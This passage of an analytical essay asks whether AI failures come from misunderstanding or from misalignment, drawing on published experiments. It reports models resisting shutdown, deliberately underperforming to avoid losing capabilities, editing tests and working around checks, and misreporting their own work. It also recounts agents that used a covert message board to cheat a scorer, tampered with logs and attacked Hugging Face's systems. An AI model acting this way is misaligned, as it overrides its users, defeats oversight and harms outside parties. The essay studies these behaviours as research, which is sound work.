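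One possible explanation is that the models had conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. The user told the model to keep asking for problems until it received "Done", and then to submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that let the shutdown happen could not submit its answers. The team ran 1,000 episodes with each version of the instructions.

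| Instructions about shutdown | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The team wrote the clarified instructions for Gemini, but they worked equally well on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and that this set-up provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

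In these figures, Gemini complied only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem. If it first looked at a file or tried to submit its answers early, that counted as non-compliance, even if it then let the machine shut down. The 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of episodes. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates can't be compared directly. The strict measure makes the 100 per cent compliance rate more impressive. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate for that wording is probably below about 0.3 per cent, though the team doesn't claim that the wording would work in other settings.

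Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's conclusion. When Gemini was told to allow a shutdown but did not comply, it always wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least not lose its progress. In 33 per cent of the non-compliant episodes without advance instructions, and 89 per cent of the smaller number with them, it also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge.

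But the prompt that raised compliance from 84 to 100 per cent both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for the next problem. The team added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes took no action at all, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown, which the strict measure counts as a failure. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply, and it isn't clear how much came from settling which instruction mattered more.

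### Resistance under explicit instructions

Palisade's later results are harder to explain by unclear wording. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. Some interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. How often they resisted varied greatly between models and also depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction.

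In earlier tests, Palisade had left little doubt about priorities by instructing models to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of tests with that instruction. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up and found that they worked less well than its own wording. The team took this as further evidence that models are highly sensitive to how people instruct them. It argued that a change of wording would not so easily overcome a strong and robust drive to survive, but acknowledged that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation.

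Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the resistance came from an overall drive to survive, and that they too thought it came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. They noted that an instruction giving shutdown priority over all others did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that eliminates almost any particular behaviour, and that finding one doesn't explain what caused the behaviour. They acknowledged that readers should likewise want to know how hard researchers searched for a prompt that produces worrying behaviour, and said they had found this one on about their second attempt.

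The two groups therefore largely agree about survival, but the knowledge test is about whether the model knew what the user wanted. If a model knows that the user wants it to shut down and overrides her to finish some sums, it is misaligned on this test even if it has no interest in its own survival. Google DeepMind describes the behaviour as an accident risk, meaning that neither the user nor the model intended the harm. To support that description, the team needs evidence that the model didn't realise what the user wanted, and ruling out a survival drive doesn't provide it.

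One commenter on the study doubted that the original warning was very ambiguous, because a person told during a maths quiz to let anyone who asks take her pen wouldn't hide the pen. A member of the DeepMind team compared the situation to an escape room. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, most players will assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. The 89 per cent figure suggests that Gemini often considered something like this. If Gemini believed it, then it had misunderstood the user in a way that more forceful wording might not correct, because a more forceful announcement could also be part of a game.

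Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Developers generally intend system prompts to carry more authority than what a user says. Moving the instruction there doesn't make the wish any less clear, so confusion about the wish doesn't explain the change, and a deliberate decision to disobey doesn't obviously explain it either.

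### A clear order can outweigh a motive

In a comment on Google DeepMind's study, Oliver Habryka offered a different explanation of the same data. A model may realise that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, but not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. Clearer instructions would then stop the behaviour by giving the model a stronger reason to obey, even if there was no misunderstanding to correct.

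A simple model with invented numbers shows why the compliance rates can't settle this. Let p be the agent's confidence that the user wants it to stop, s the strength of its tendency to do what it thinks the user wants under an order worded this way, and t the pull of finishing the task. The agent stops if

p × s > t

Suppose t = 6 for two agents. The first is unsure what the user wants, with p = 0.5 and s = 10, so ps = 5 and it carries on. A clarification raises p to 0.9, so ps = 9 and it stops. The second is already confident, with p = 0.9, but the mild order gives it s = 5, so ps = 4.5 and it also carries on. A firmer order raises s to 10, and it stops. Both agents resist under the first prompt and comply under the second, but only the first was unsure what the user wanted.

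The study's control experiment doesn't distinguish the two agents. When the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers, t is close to zero, so both agents comply. The warning about a replacement model tests for a survival drive, which neither agent has.

Another commenter nearly eliminated the resistance with a different kind of change. The new prompt described a scoring scheme in which the model earned points for solving the problems, unless a shutdown notice appeared, in which case it earned points for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. The commenter suspected that these models behave as if a hidden grader were watching, as in their training. The prompt clarified the instructions but also changed what earned the model points, so the result gives some support to Habryka's reading. At the least, it shows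 that resistance can nearly disappear under a prompt that does much more than correct a belief about the user's wishes.

In the discussion that followed, one of the study's researchers distinguished between a goal given in the prompt and a goal the model carries from one conversation to another. The first worried him less, because a developer might control it by stating that certain constraints always come first. Habryka replied that a model could work out the advantages of avoiding shutdown anew in every conversation, so developers would have to anticipate each harmful shortcut separately. This disagreement is mostly about future systems, but Habryka's explanation matters for the knowledge test because it allows that a model that resisted shutdown was fully aware of what the user wanted.

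Researchers could separate confusion from disobedience by varying information and firmness independently. Some prompts would repeat the original order more emphatically without adding anything about its priority. Others would show what the user wants without ordering anything, for example through an earlier message in which she tells a colleague that she doesn't mind losing the answers. If only the second kind of prompt reduces resistance, the model was probably missing information. The separation would be imperfect, because emphasis also suggests that the user means what she says.

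### Reading the reasoning, then testing it

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to turn such experiments into a general method for investigating a model's motives. It describes six environments in which models do something worrying. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then test them by altering the environment, adding other methods where needed. Since nobody knows the true motive, the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

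*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a July 2026 essay from the same line of research, takes its distinction between misalignment and mistakes from DeepMind's 2025 plan. Its example is a model that deletes code that monitors its actions. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that asks for approval before deletions should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around it.

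Singh and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full chain of thought is open to researchers, on easy arithmetic. According to a documentation file, the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs, which looks like an attempt to protect itself. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores brought the penalty, R1 underperformed in only about 1 per cent of runs, which shows that it could do the sums.

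R1's reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether the user wanted a high score or a low one, and sometimes ended in the conclusion that it was supposed to fail, which suggested another explanation. The researchers therefore made two sets of changes meant to correct this belief without telling R1 to do well. In one, they removed a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation, and marked the section on penalties as being for developers only. In the other, they moved that section into a changelog, with a note that the developers had removed it so that models wouldn't see it during testing, but that the penalties still applied. With these changes, underperformance fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent in R1, and from 31.6 per cent to zero in o3.

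The second set of changes is better evidence because it leaves the penalties in force. A model that wanted to avoid losing its knowledge still had as much reason to fail, but it had different evidence about whether the developers meant the penalties as a hint. The note "for developers only" is more doubtful evidence because, as the researchers later acknowledged, a model could read it as an order to ignore the penalties.

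Singh and colleagues also tried telling R1 directly that the aim was an accurate picture of its maximum mathematical ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9 per cent of runs. In many of these runs, it acknowledged the sentence in its reasoning and then argued that it had to score 50 per cent or less to be deployed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sentence failed to change how R1 understood the situation. They may be right, since its reasoning treats deployment as what the user wants. But the developers had told R1 what they wanted, and it noted this and did something else, which many people would describe as knowing and disobeying. If researchers can always say that a clarification "didn't work" when the behaviour persists, no result will count against confusion. They need to decide beforehand what would show that the model had understood.

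### Whether o3 misread the testers

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of similar behaviour, objected in detail to the claim about o3. He accepted that confusion could explain the new results taken alone, but argued that it could not explain everything researchers had seen o3 do in arithmetic tests of this kind. He argued that at least some of its underperformance came from trying to avoid the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

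His main evidence was that o3 underperformed when a high score would stop its deployment or remove its knowledge, but not when it would only lose the model points, lead someone to update a spreadsheet, or affect European regulation. A model that mistook any odd rule in the documentation for a hint should have failed on purpose in the last three cases too.

A researcher who co-wrote *Why Did My Model Do That?* replied that the prompt mentioned deployment. According to the prompt, the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, but according to the documentation, a high score would prevent deployment. The researcher argued that only penalties involving deployment created this conflict, so only they would confuse the model, and asked for results from prompts without the sentence about deployment.

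The critic then supplied results from 200 runs for each combination of prompt and consequence. With a minimal prompt, o3's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower when a high score had the original consequences. With a prompt whose label suggests that it asked for the model's maximum performance, accuracy was 14.4 points lower when the only consequence was the loss of knowledge. When the consequences were harmless, o3 did not underperform by a statistically significant amount under any of the prompts he listed. The author agreed that these results answered the objection, regretted having written that ambiguity "fully explained" o3's behaviour, and said that the team had not studied o3 as rigorously as R1.

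These figures make it unlikely that confusion about deployment fully explains o3's underperformance. The result with the maximum-performance prompt matters most for the knowledge test, because the testers seem to have said what they wanted and o3 still did worse. But o3 may have doubted that they meant it. The two groups' documentation also differed somewhat, so the new results don't show why o3 underperformed in Singh and colleagues' version.

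The critic's other arguments were weaker. He noted that it takes many explicit counter-instructions to eliminate o3's underperformance, but that would be true of both a confused model and one with a competing motive, as in the example of the two agents whose values of p and s differed. He also noted that o3, when grading its own transcripts, concluded that nobody would believe it had been confused. The author replied that a model may notice things when grading a transcript that it missed while acting.

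The critic also warned that motivated reasoning can look like honest confusion. A clearer rule can stop the behaviour in both cases, because it leaves less room for a convenient reading, and then changing the instruction doesn't distinguish them. Anthropic reports "biased reasoning" in an assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents. It could not identify a single root cause, but found that the problem had decreased over time across its released models. Its pre-release tests now include a faulty hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, which should show whether a model stretches the rules when it can't succeed within them.

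### What the new wording changed

Each of these disputes is about what the altered prompt changed. Researchers want to change only the model's belief about what the user wants, but they can't edit that belief directly by rewording a prompt, so they have to hope that the new wording changes the belief and nothing else.

Singh and colleagues describe a case in which rewording the task changed more than one thing. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to find a secret number by guessing, with unreliable hints. It cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs by looking the number up. The researchers suspected that the pressure of a formal evaluation contributed, so they presented the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell to 56.5 per cent. But Kimi also wrote more often that the game might be a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating,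 so the fall may understate how much the pressure mattered.

A factor can also appear irrelevant because a stronger one hides its effect. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors for a company in Myanmar, and found that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. It disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Moving the company to Sweden reduced the rate only to 59 per cent. But after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same move reduced it from 19 to 3 per cent. Similarly, a misunderstanding and a liking for quick fixes could each be enough to make the invoice agent edit the test. Correcting the misunderstanding would then change little, and researchers might wrongly conclude that there had been none.

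Even a large and specific effect can be hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues gave R1 a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of itself, about having made an evaluation too easy so that nobody could use the results for autonomous weapons. The evaluation form included a question about whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious. R1 answered "no" in 46.9 per cent of runs, but in only 7.4 per cent when the note came from an employee. Singh and colleagues considered whether R1 simply trusted itself more, but R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 per cent). They concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct. When they repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier instance as R1 reasoned, the rate of "no" answers fell to 33.0 per cent, which supports their conclusion but leaves much of the behaviour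 unexplained. They also say it remains unclear exactly what being consistent meant to R1.

One result in the July essay seems to show the difference between being able to recognise a problem and having recognised it. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, and gave it some sample problems to check its work. Kimi often wrote the answers to the samples into the prompt. When the software made it state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. The required statement may have led Kimi to form a belief that it had been able to form but hadn't. But the statement also created a record that someone might read, and a model that already knew it was cheating could have stopped for that reason.

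The July essay lists this among ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The list is a good reason not to infer a motive from a bad action alone. But it includes Google DeepMind's account of shutdown resistance, to which Habryka's objection still applies, and some of the other explanations also rest mainly on the fact that clarifying the prompt stopped the behaviour.

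Researchers can reduce the problem by deriving several predictions from a hypothesis and testing each in a different way. Kimi K2 Thinking again provides an example. It had to add an automatic check to a programming project, but existing errors in the code blocked its change. In 13 per cent of runs, it broke its instructions by working around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors. When they described the situation and asked what should happen, none of its answers was to leave the errors alone. Together, these results suggest that Kimi was avoiding work rather than misreading the task.

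The results don't show that Kimi believed it was defying the user when it took a shortcut. The researchers reasoned that a model which believed this would try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking a shortcut than after doing the work properly. The researchers don't count this as evidence that Kimi lacked the belief. Kimi might have recognised the test, failed to see that a narrow review would help hide the shortcut, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal it, as people at work sometimes are.

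### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the question of what a model knew arose over a real attack, when agents running on an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that the model is for internal use only and that it intends its agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly from the period 7 to 13 July, without payment from OpenAI.

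They found that about 1,200 agents, each in what should have been a closed environment, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in a hacking evaluation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents developed a general way of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. According to METR, the main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

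The agents' attempts to get around the scorer show that they had registered that it would reject what they were doing, but not that OpenAI would object to an attack on another company. The agents' task in the evaluation was to hack, so an agent might have thought that any system it could reach was part of the exercise. That would be a remarkable misunderstanding, but the knowledge test is supposed to detect misunderstandings of this kind. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but this doesn't settle the matter, because many of them may never have considered joining.

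To test whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want the attack, researchers proposed telling it that it would be watched. A model that thinks the attack is welcome has no obvious reason to stop when OpenAI is watching. If the notice greatly reduced attacks but left permitted hacking unchanged, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model distinguished the two and expected someone to object to the attacks. This would be better evidence than a drop after a prompt that forbade attacking outside companies, because that prompt would tell the model what OpenAI wanted.

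But a notice about monitoring can convey much the same information. "We are watching for attacks on outside systems" practically states the rule. Even a bare "OpenAI staff will read this session" might lead an agent to consider for the first time what the staff would think. The notice would then have caused a belief that the original agents, which had no notice, might never have formed. The agents might also stop cheating because a person reading the session could disqualify the result and take away their score. To rule this out, researchers could tell some of them that the readers cannot affect the score.

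If the attacks continued at the same rate, the result would be even harder to interpret. The agents might have thought the attacks were allowed, not believed the notice, or known OpenAI would object but cared more about the score. Only the first would count as a mistake under the knowledge test.

Rerunning the events would also be difficult. According to the July essay, investigators need the full transcript and a copy of the files, and even these may not be enough if the model interacted with outside live services. Nobody can repeat an attack on a real company as an experiment, so researchers would have to simulate Hugging Face, and the agents might detect the simulation. If every agent received the notice, fewer might post about the attack on the message board, and others might then stay out of it only because they had heard less about it. Researchers could avoid this by restoring one agent's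 session to the moment before it joined the attack, keeping all the messages it had read, and adding only the notice.

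## Ways to repair or replace the test

Even if the notice stopped the attacks, researchers would have to decide whether an expectation prompted by the notice counts as knowing what OpenAI wanted. The knowledge test doesn't settle this. Researchers could repair the test by saying what "knew" means each time they use it, or by using it only where the answer is clear. They could also stop asking about knowledge and judge a system by its results or by what a reasonable agent in its place would have understood.

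### Naming the knower, the access and the reading

A relative version of the test replaces "the model knew what was wanted" with "K had the information that the user wanted A, with access D, on reading R of the instruction." K can be the network, the character, the conversation or the deployed system. D specifies how much elicitation the researchers allowed and whether the information had to be able to affect the action. R specifies whose understanding of the instruction counts. If the claim is true and the system could have done A, its failure to do A is misalignment relative to K, D and R. Otherwise, it is a capability failure relative to the same three choices.

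This version can end some disputes, because two researchers who disagree about whether an agent knew what was wanted may find that one meant the network and the other meant the assistant.

Existing methods for sorting failures already rely on a choice of knower, though often an unstated one. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses a checklist to determine whether the agent had all the required information, from the user, the context or earlier tool outputs, by the step where it went wrong. The checklist separates agents that ignored a directive from agents that misunderstood the user, and both from cases where the information never appeared. The knower here is in effect the conversation. *ConflictBench* (2026) has a judge sort failures into lack of capability and misaligned values, largely from the reasoning the model wrote, so its knower is closer to the character.

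*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) counts it as an alignment failure when a model knows its output is bad and submits it anyway. A language model assigned the labels, and they agreed almost perfectly when it repeated the work, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels are right about what a model knew. The same transcript could receive different verdicts under these three schemes, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

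The relative version is hard to use because it multiplies claims. Four possible knowers, four conditions on the information (readable, influential, available and reportable) and ten developers' readings give 160 claims about a single edit. A company could also pick whichever combination excuses its product, for example by naming the character as the knower whenever its agent cheats in apparent good faith. To prevent this, researchers would have to name the combination before they see the failure.

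### Judging only clear cases

Another repair keeps the ordinary meaning of "knew" but applies it to fewer cases. A failure counts as misalignment only if competent readers of the instruction and its context agree on what the user wanted, the model showed before acting that it recognised this, and the model was able to do it. All other failures are left unclassified, so they don't count as capability failures either.

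Courts sometimes decline to apply a rule for similar reasons. He et al. describe the American doctrine of "void for vagueness", often invoked by defendants in criminal cases, which requires a law to be clear enough to guide behaviour. Under another principle, courts apply neither of two provisions that truly contradict each other. He et al. suggest that AI developers could adopt similar doctrines for the written principles they train models on.

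Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, restrict accusations of lying in much the same way. They ask a model about a fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. In a separate prompt, they give it a reason to say something false. If its answers without pressure are inconsistent, they record that it has "no belief" and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie. They also leave out widely disputed facts. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

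MASK tests what a model believes about the world, though, not what it believes the user wants. A model that writes a false press statement on request may be lying to the public while doing what the user asked. Researchers could adapt the method by repeatedly asking the invoice agent what the developer wants, in sessions where it has nothing to repair, and dropping the cases where its answers vary. They would still need evidence from the session in which it made the edit.

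Many failures can't be classified under that requirement, since the models AISI studied often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. A developer could also reduce the number of clear cases without reducing the cheating by training a model to write less.

### Judging by results

Some alignment researchers prefer a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. Under this definition, a system has an alignment problem if its result is not really what the user wanted and it "could have", in some sense, given her what she wanted. A map application with a confusing menu can have this problem, and so can a superintelligent system with its own aims. The two cases differ mainly in how much harm the problem does.

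This definition doesn't require finding a knower, but "could have" is as open to interpretation as it was in Leike's version. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes "could have" measurable. In the paper's example, payments on a website keep timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries them. The logs show that the customer has usually been charged already, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge people twice.

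The benchmark has 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements that the project sets. An agent can discover all five from the code, the records or test runs. In one condition, the agent receives the full specification, and in another it receives an instruction written by a simulated user who understands only part of the task. The files and the scoring stay the same, so success with the full specification shows that the agent could have done the work.

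GPT-5.6-Sol met every requirement in 64.1 per cent of tasks with the full specification and in 10.9 per cent at its first attempt with the partial instruction. The scores of the eight strongest models fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points, although they were told to treat the instruction as evidence and decide for themselves what the work needed. Because the full specification lists the requirements, success with it shows that the agent can carry them out, but not that it could have found them. Human reviewers confirmed that the evidence was available, but it may have been too hard for these models to find.

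Liu and colleagues call what is missing "outcome alignment" and also describe it as an ability that developers should build into the next generation of models. They thus treat one shortfall as both an alignment problem and a lack of ability. That may well be right, but it gives up the distinction the knowledge test was supposed to draw between the two.

### Breakdowns that developers object to

Under a results-based definition, someone must also say what the user wanted, and the user is an obvious choice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back. The study covered 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories (shared stores of a project's code), recorded between September 2024 and April 2026.

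GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every such episode, with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded records that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. In many of the discarded records, it had criticised an agent for something the developer had never complained about, or had relied on events outside the log. Two experts checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93 per cent genuine.

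GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by its form, cause, cost and resolution. An episode could have more than one form.

| Form | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit rule from the developer | 38% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Misstated the status of its own work | 23% |
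| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the technical problem | 12% |
| Overreach | Did things beyond the request | 10% |
| Execution error | Issued a malformed command or tool call | 3% |

In one case of misread intent, a developer asked whether a page of memes could be split into several pages. The agent made the page scroll endlessly and called this pagination. The developer then asked how to reach the next page.

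In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The damage was easy to reverse in 8.4 per cent and hard to reverse in 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent. In one of those 11, the developer said that an agent's changes to a cloud service had destroyed user data. The log showed a resolution in only 9.3 per cent of episodes, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a repair. Of these resolutions, 91.5 per cent came after the developer explicitly pushed back, 5.5 per cent came when the developer took over, and 3.0 per cent came when the agent corrected itself.

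The damage figures are less exact than they look, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity label in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes. Its labels differed from those of a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on whether an episode involved lost effort or easily reversed damage. Both models rarely labelled damage as hard to reverse.

This definition works on ordinary sessions and needs no theory of what a model is, which is a great advantage. But it treats any behavior that nobody objects to as aligned. If the invoice agent reports that all tests pass and the developer believes it, she has no reason to object, and the edit doesn't count as misalignment until a customer complains. An agent that got better at hiding such edits would seem better aligned. The definition also includes plain programming mistakes, which most people would call capability failures.

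The study's labels for causes don't restore the distinction either. The largest category, at 36 per cent, covers agents that received a clear instruction and didn't follow it, and whose logs suggested no more specific explanation. It could include both forgetful and disobedient agents. For another 27 per cent of episodes, Tang and colleagues record that nobody could determine the cause from the log.

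### What a reasonable agent would have understood

Courts have long had to judge people whose thoughts they can't inspect, and companies, which have no single mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI programs by two methods the law already uses. One is to ascribe an intention to an actor regardless of what the actor really intended, for example by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to compare the actor's conduct with that of a reasonable person.

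One possible repair borrows a rule from the law of agency, which covers people who act for someone else. Under that rule, an agent's understanding of her employer's objectives is reasonable if it fits what the employer has expressed and what a reasonable person in her position would infer. Applied to the knowledge test, the rule counts a failure against a system if a reasonable agent with the same instruction and files would have understood what the user wanted and could have done it.

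Ayres and Balkin offer their standards as a way to assign liability, not to diagnose faults. They argue that courts consider a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. If courts could punish people for threats they didn't realise they were making, others might be afraid to speak. Current AI programs have no liberty to protect, and a company shouldn't owe its customers less care because it has replaced an employee with a program. The people and companies that design and use the program are responsible.

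Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also place responsibility on people, but they object to the argument that AI systems can't have legally relevant intentions because they lack minds. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's inner state. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm claimed he had been joking, and the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. They think the law could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one purpose without treating it as intentional for all purposes.

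A court could apply an objective standard without a probe, using the instruction, the files and the record of what the agent did. The standard would also catch an agent that had kept itself ignorant, such as the editor that tells the reader to leave tax rules out of its summaries. A reasonable agent could often infer requirements that the instruction omits. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56 per cent of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. They judged that an agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later additions from the project.

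Someone still has to decide how able the reasonable agent is. A careful programmer might overlook one line in 10,000 pages of documentation that a language model can search in minutes. If the standard follows the best available model, an agent that met it last year may fall short today even if its behaviour hasn't changed. More seriously, the standard doesn't distinguish an agent that misread the billing specification from one that understood it and cheated, because both fall short of what a reasonable agent would have done. A customer has grounds for compensation in both cases, but the developer can't learn from the standard what to fix.

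### Three hard cases

The responses differ on three versions of the invoice case. In the unused-signal case, the agent has opened the billing specification and can repair the program, but it edits the test without comment. A probe detects a signal that the developer wants a repair, but reversing that signal never changes what the agent does, even when the repair is easy. In the long-session case, the network has a usable signal of the developer's wishes, but the assistant it portrays seems to sincerely believe that the test is outdated. In the split-instruction case, the agent corrects a faulty test and reports the change. Six of the ten developers approve, and four say that their instruction forbade it.

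| Response | Unused signal | Long session | Split instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative claim | Knew, if readable information is enough; did not know, if it had to be available | Network knew; character did not | A failure on four readings and not on six |
| Clear cases only | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| "Could have" given the wanted result | Alignment problem | Alignment problem | Depends on whose wishes count |
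| Developer pushback | Misalignment if she objects | Misalignment if she objects | Misalignment if one of the four objects |
| Reasonable agent | Fell short | Fell short | Probably met the standard |

Someone applying the clear-case rule to the long session could have called the edit misalignment because the agent told the developer early on that the total was 110. The agent later wrote that the test was outdated, and Ren and colleagues would treat conflicting answers like these as no belief. The rule therefore has to specify how close to the action the model must show its understanding.

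The reasonable-agent standard gives a more useful answer than the others on the split instruction. If sensible people read the instruction both ways, an agent that acts on either reading and reports what it did has probably behaved reasonably. The answer would change if programmers at this company always asked before editing a test. A court might also ask why ten people gave an agent an instruction that they disagreed about how to read.

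Something like the unused signal occurs in practice. In 21 of the 100 failed attempts with partial instructions that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent ran a check that printed the violation but made no edit in response through all four of its submissions. The evidence was in the conversation, where anyone could read it, so a developer would be quicker to say that the agent knew. But text in the prompt can go unused just as a signal in the network can, and a printed error doesn't show that the agent understood it.

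### Which faults greater ability cures

The knowledge test was meant to help developers decide when to wait for a more capable model. A more capable agent might well connect the specification to its choice of fix, which would solve the problem in the unused-signal case, but greater ability would not necessarily solve the problem in the long-session case. Both cases get the same verdict under the "could have" definition, and also under the reasonable-agent standard, so developers can't use either one to determine which case waiting would help.

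The relative claim can distinguish the case of the unused signal from the long session if researchers choose the right combination of knower and information to count. If the conversation is the knower and only available information counts, the agent did not know what was wanted in the case of the unused signal but did know in the long session, which matches the likely remedies. If the character is the knower, both cases count as capability failures.

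When the clear-case rule classes a failure as misalignment, that is good evidence that greater understanding won't help, because the model already understood what was wanted. Ren and colleagues' results fit this. Across 27 models, accuracy about facts rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The larger models also differed in how their developers had fine-tuned them, so size may not be what made them less honest. Greater ability can also remove a temptation without changing the model's motives. An agent that edits tests because fixing the code takes too long will edit them less often once it can fix code quickly, though it may start again when the bugs get harder.

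Some who define alignment by results add that a problem found at only one level of capability usually isn't about alignment. On this view, a problem that persists across more and less capable systems is a sign of misalignment, and researchers can look for such problems without deciding what any model knew. *No More, No Less* (2026) compares command-line agents that encounter both useful hints and instructions unrelated to the user's task. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability but comparatively low alignment with the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability. The most capable agent is therefore not necessarily one that keeps to the user's task.

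Records of pushback can show such patterns over time. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment became less frequent per message from the developer between February 2025 and April 2026. Among the remaining episodes, the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell, while those of broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than it rewards following a developer's rules or reporting honestly. The rising shares don't mean that these faults became more common, since the total was falling and the models, tools and tasks all changed over the period. Such trends also describe kinds of fault, so they can't explain why the developer's own agent changed 110 to 100.

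The reasonable-agent standard could still lead someone to find out whether a model knew what was wanted. If a company has to pay for wrong invoices whether its agent misunderstood or cheated, it has a good reason to investigate which happened, so that it can choose a remedy that would prevent more wrong invoices.
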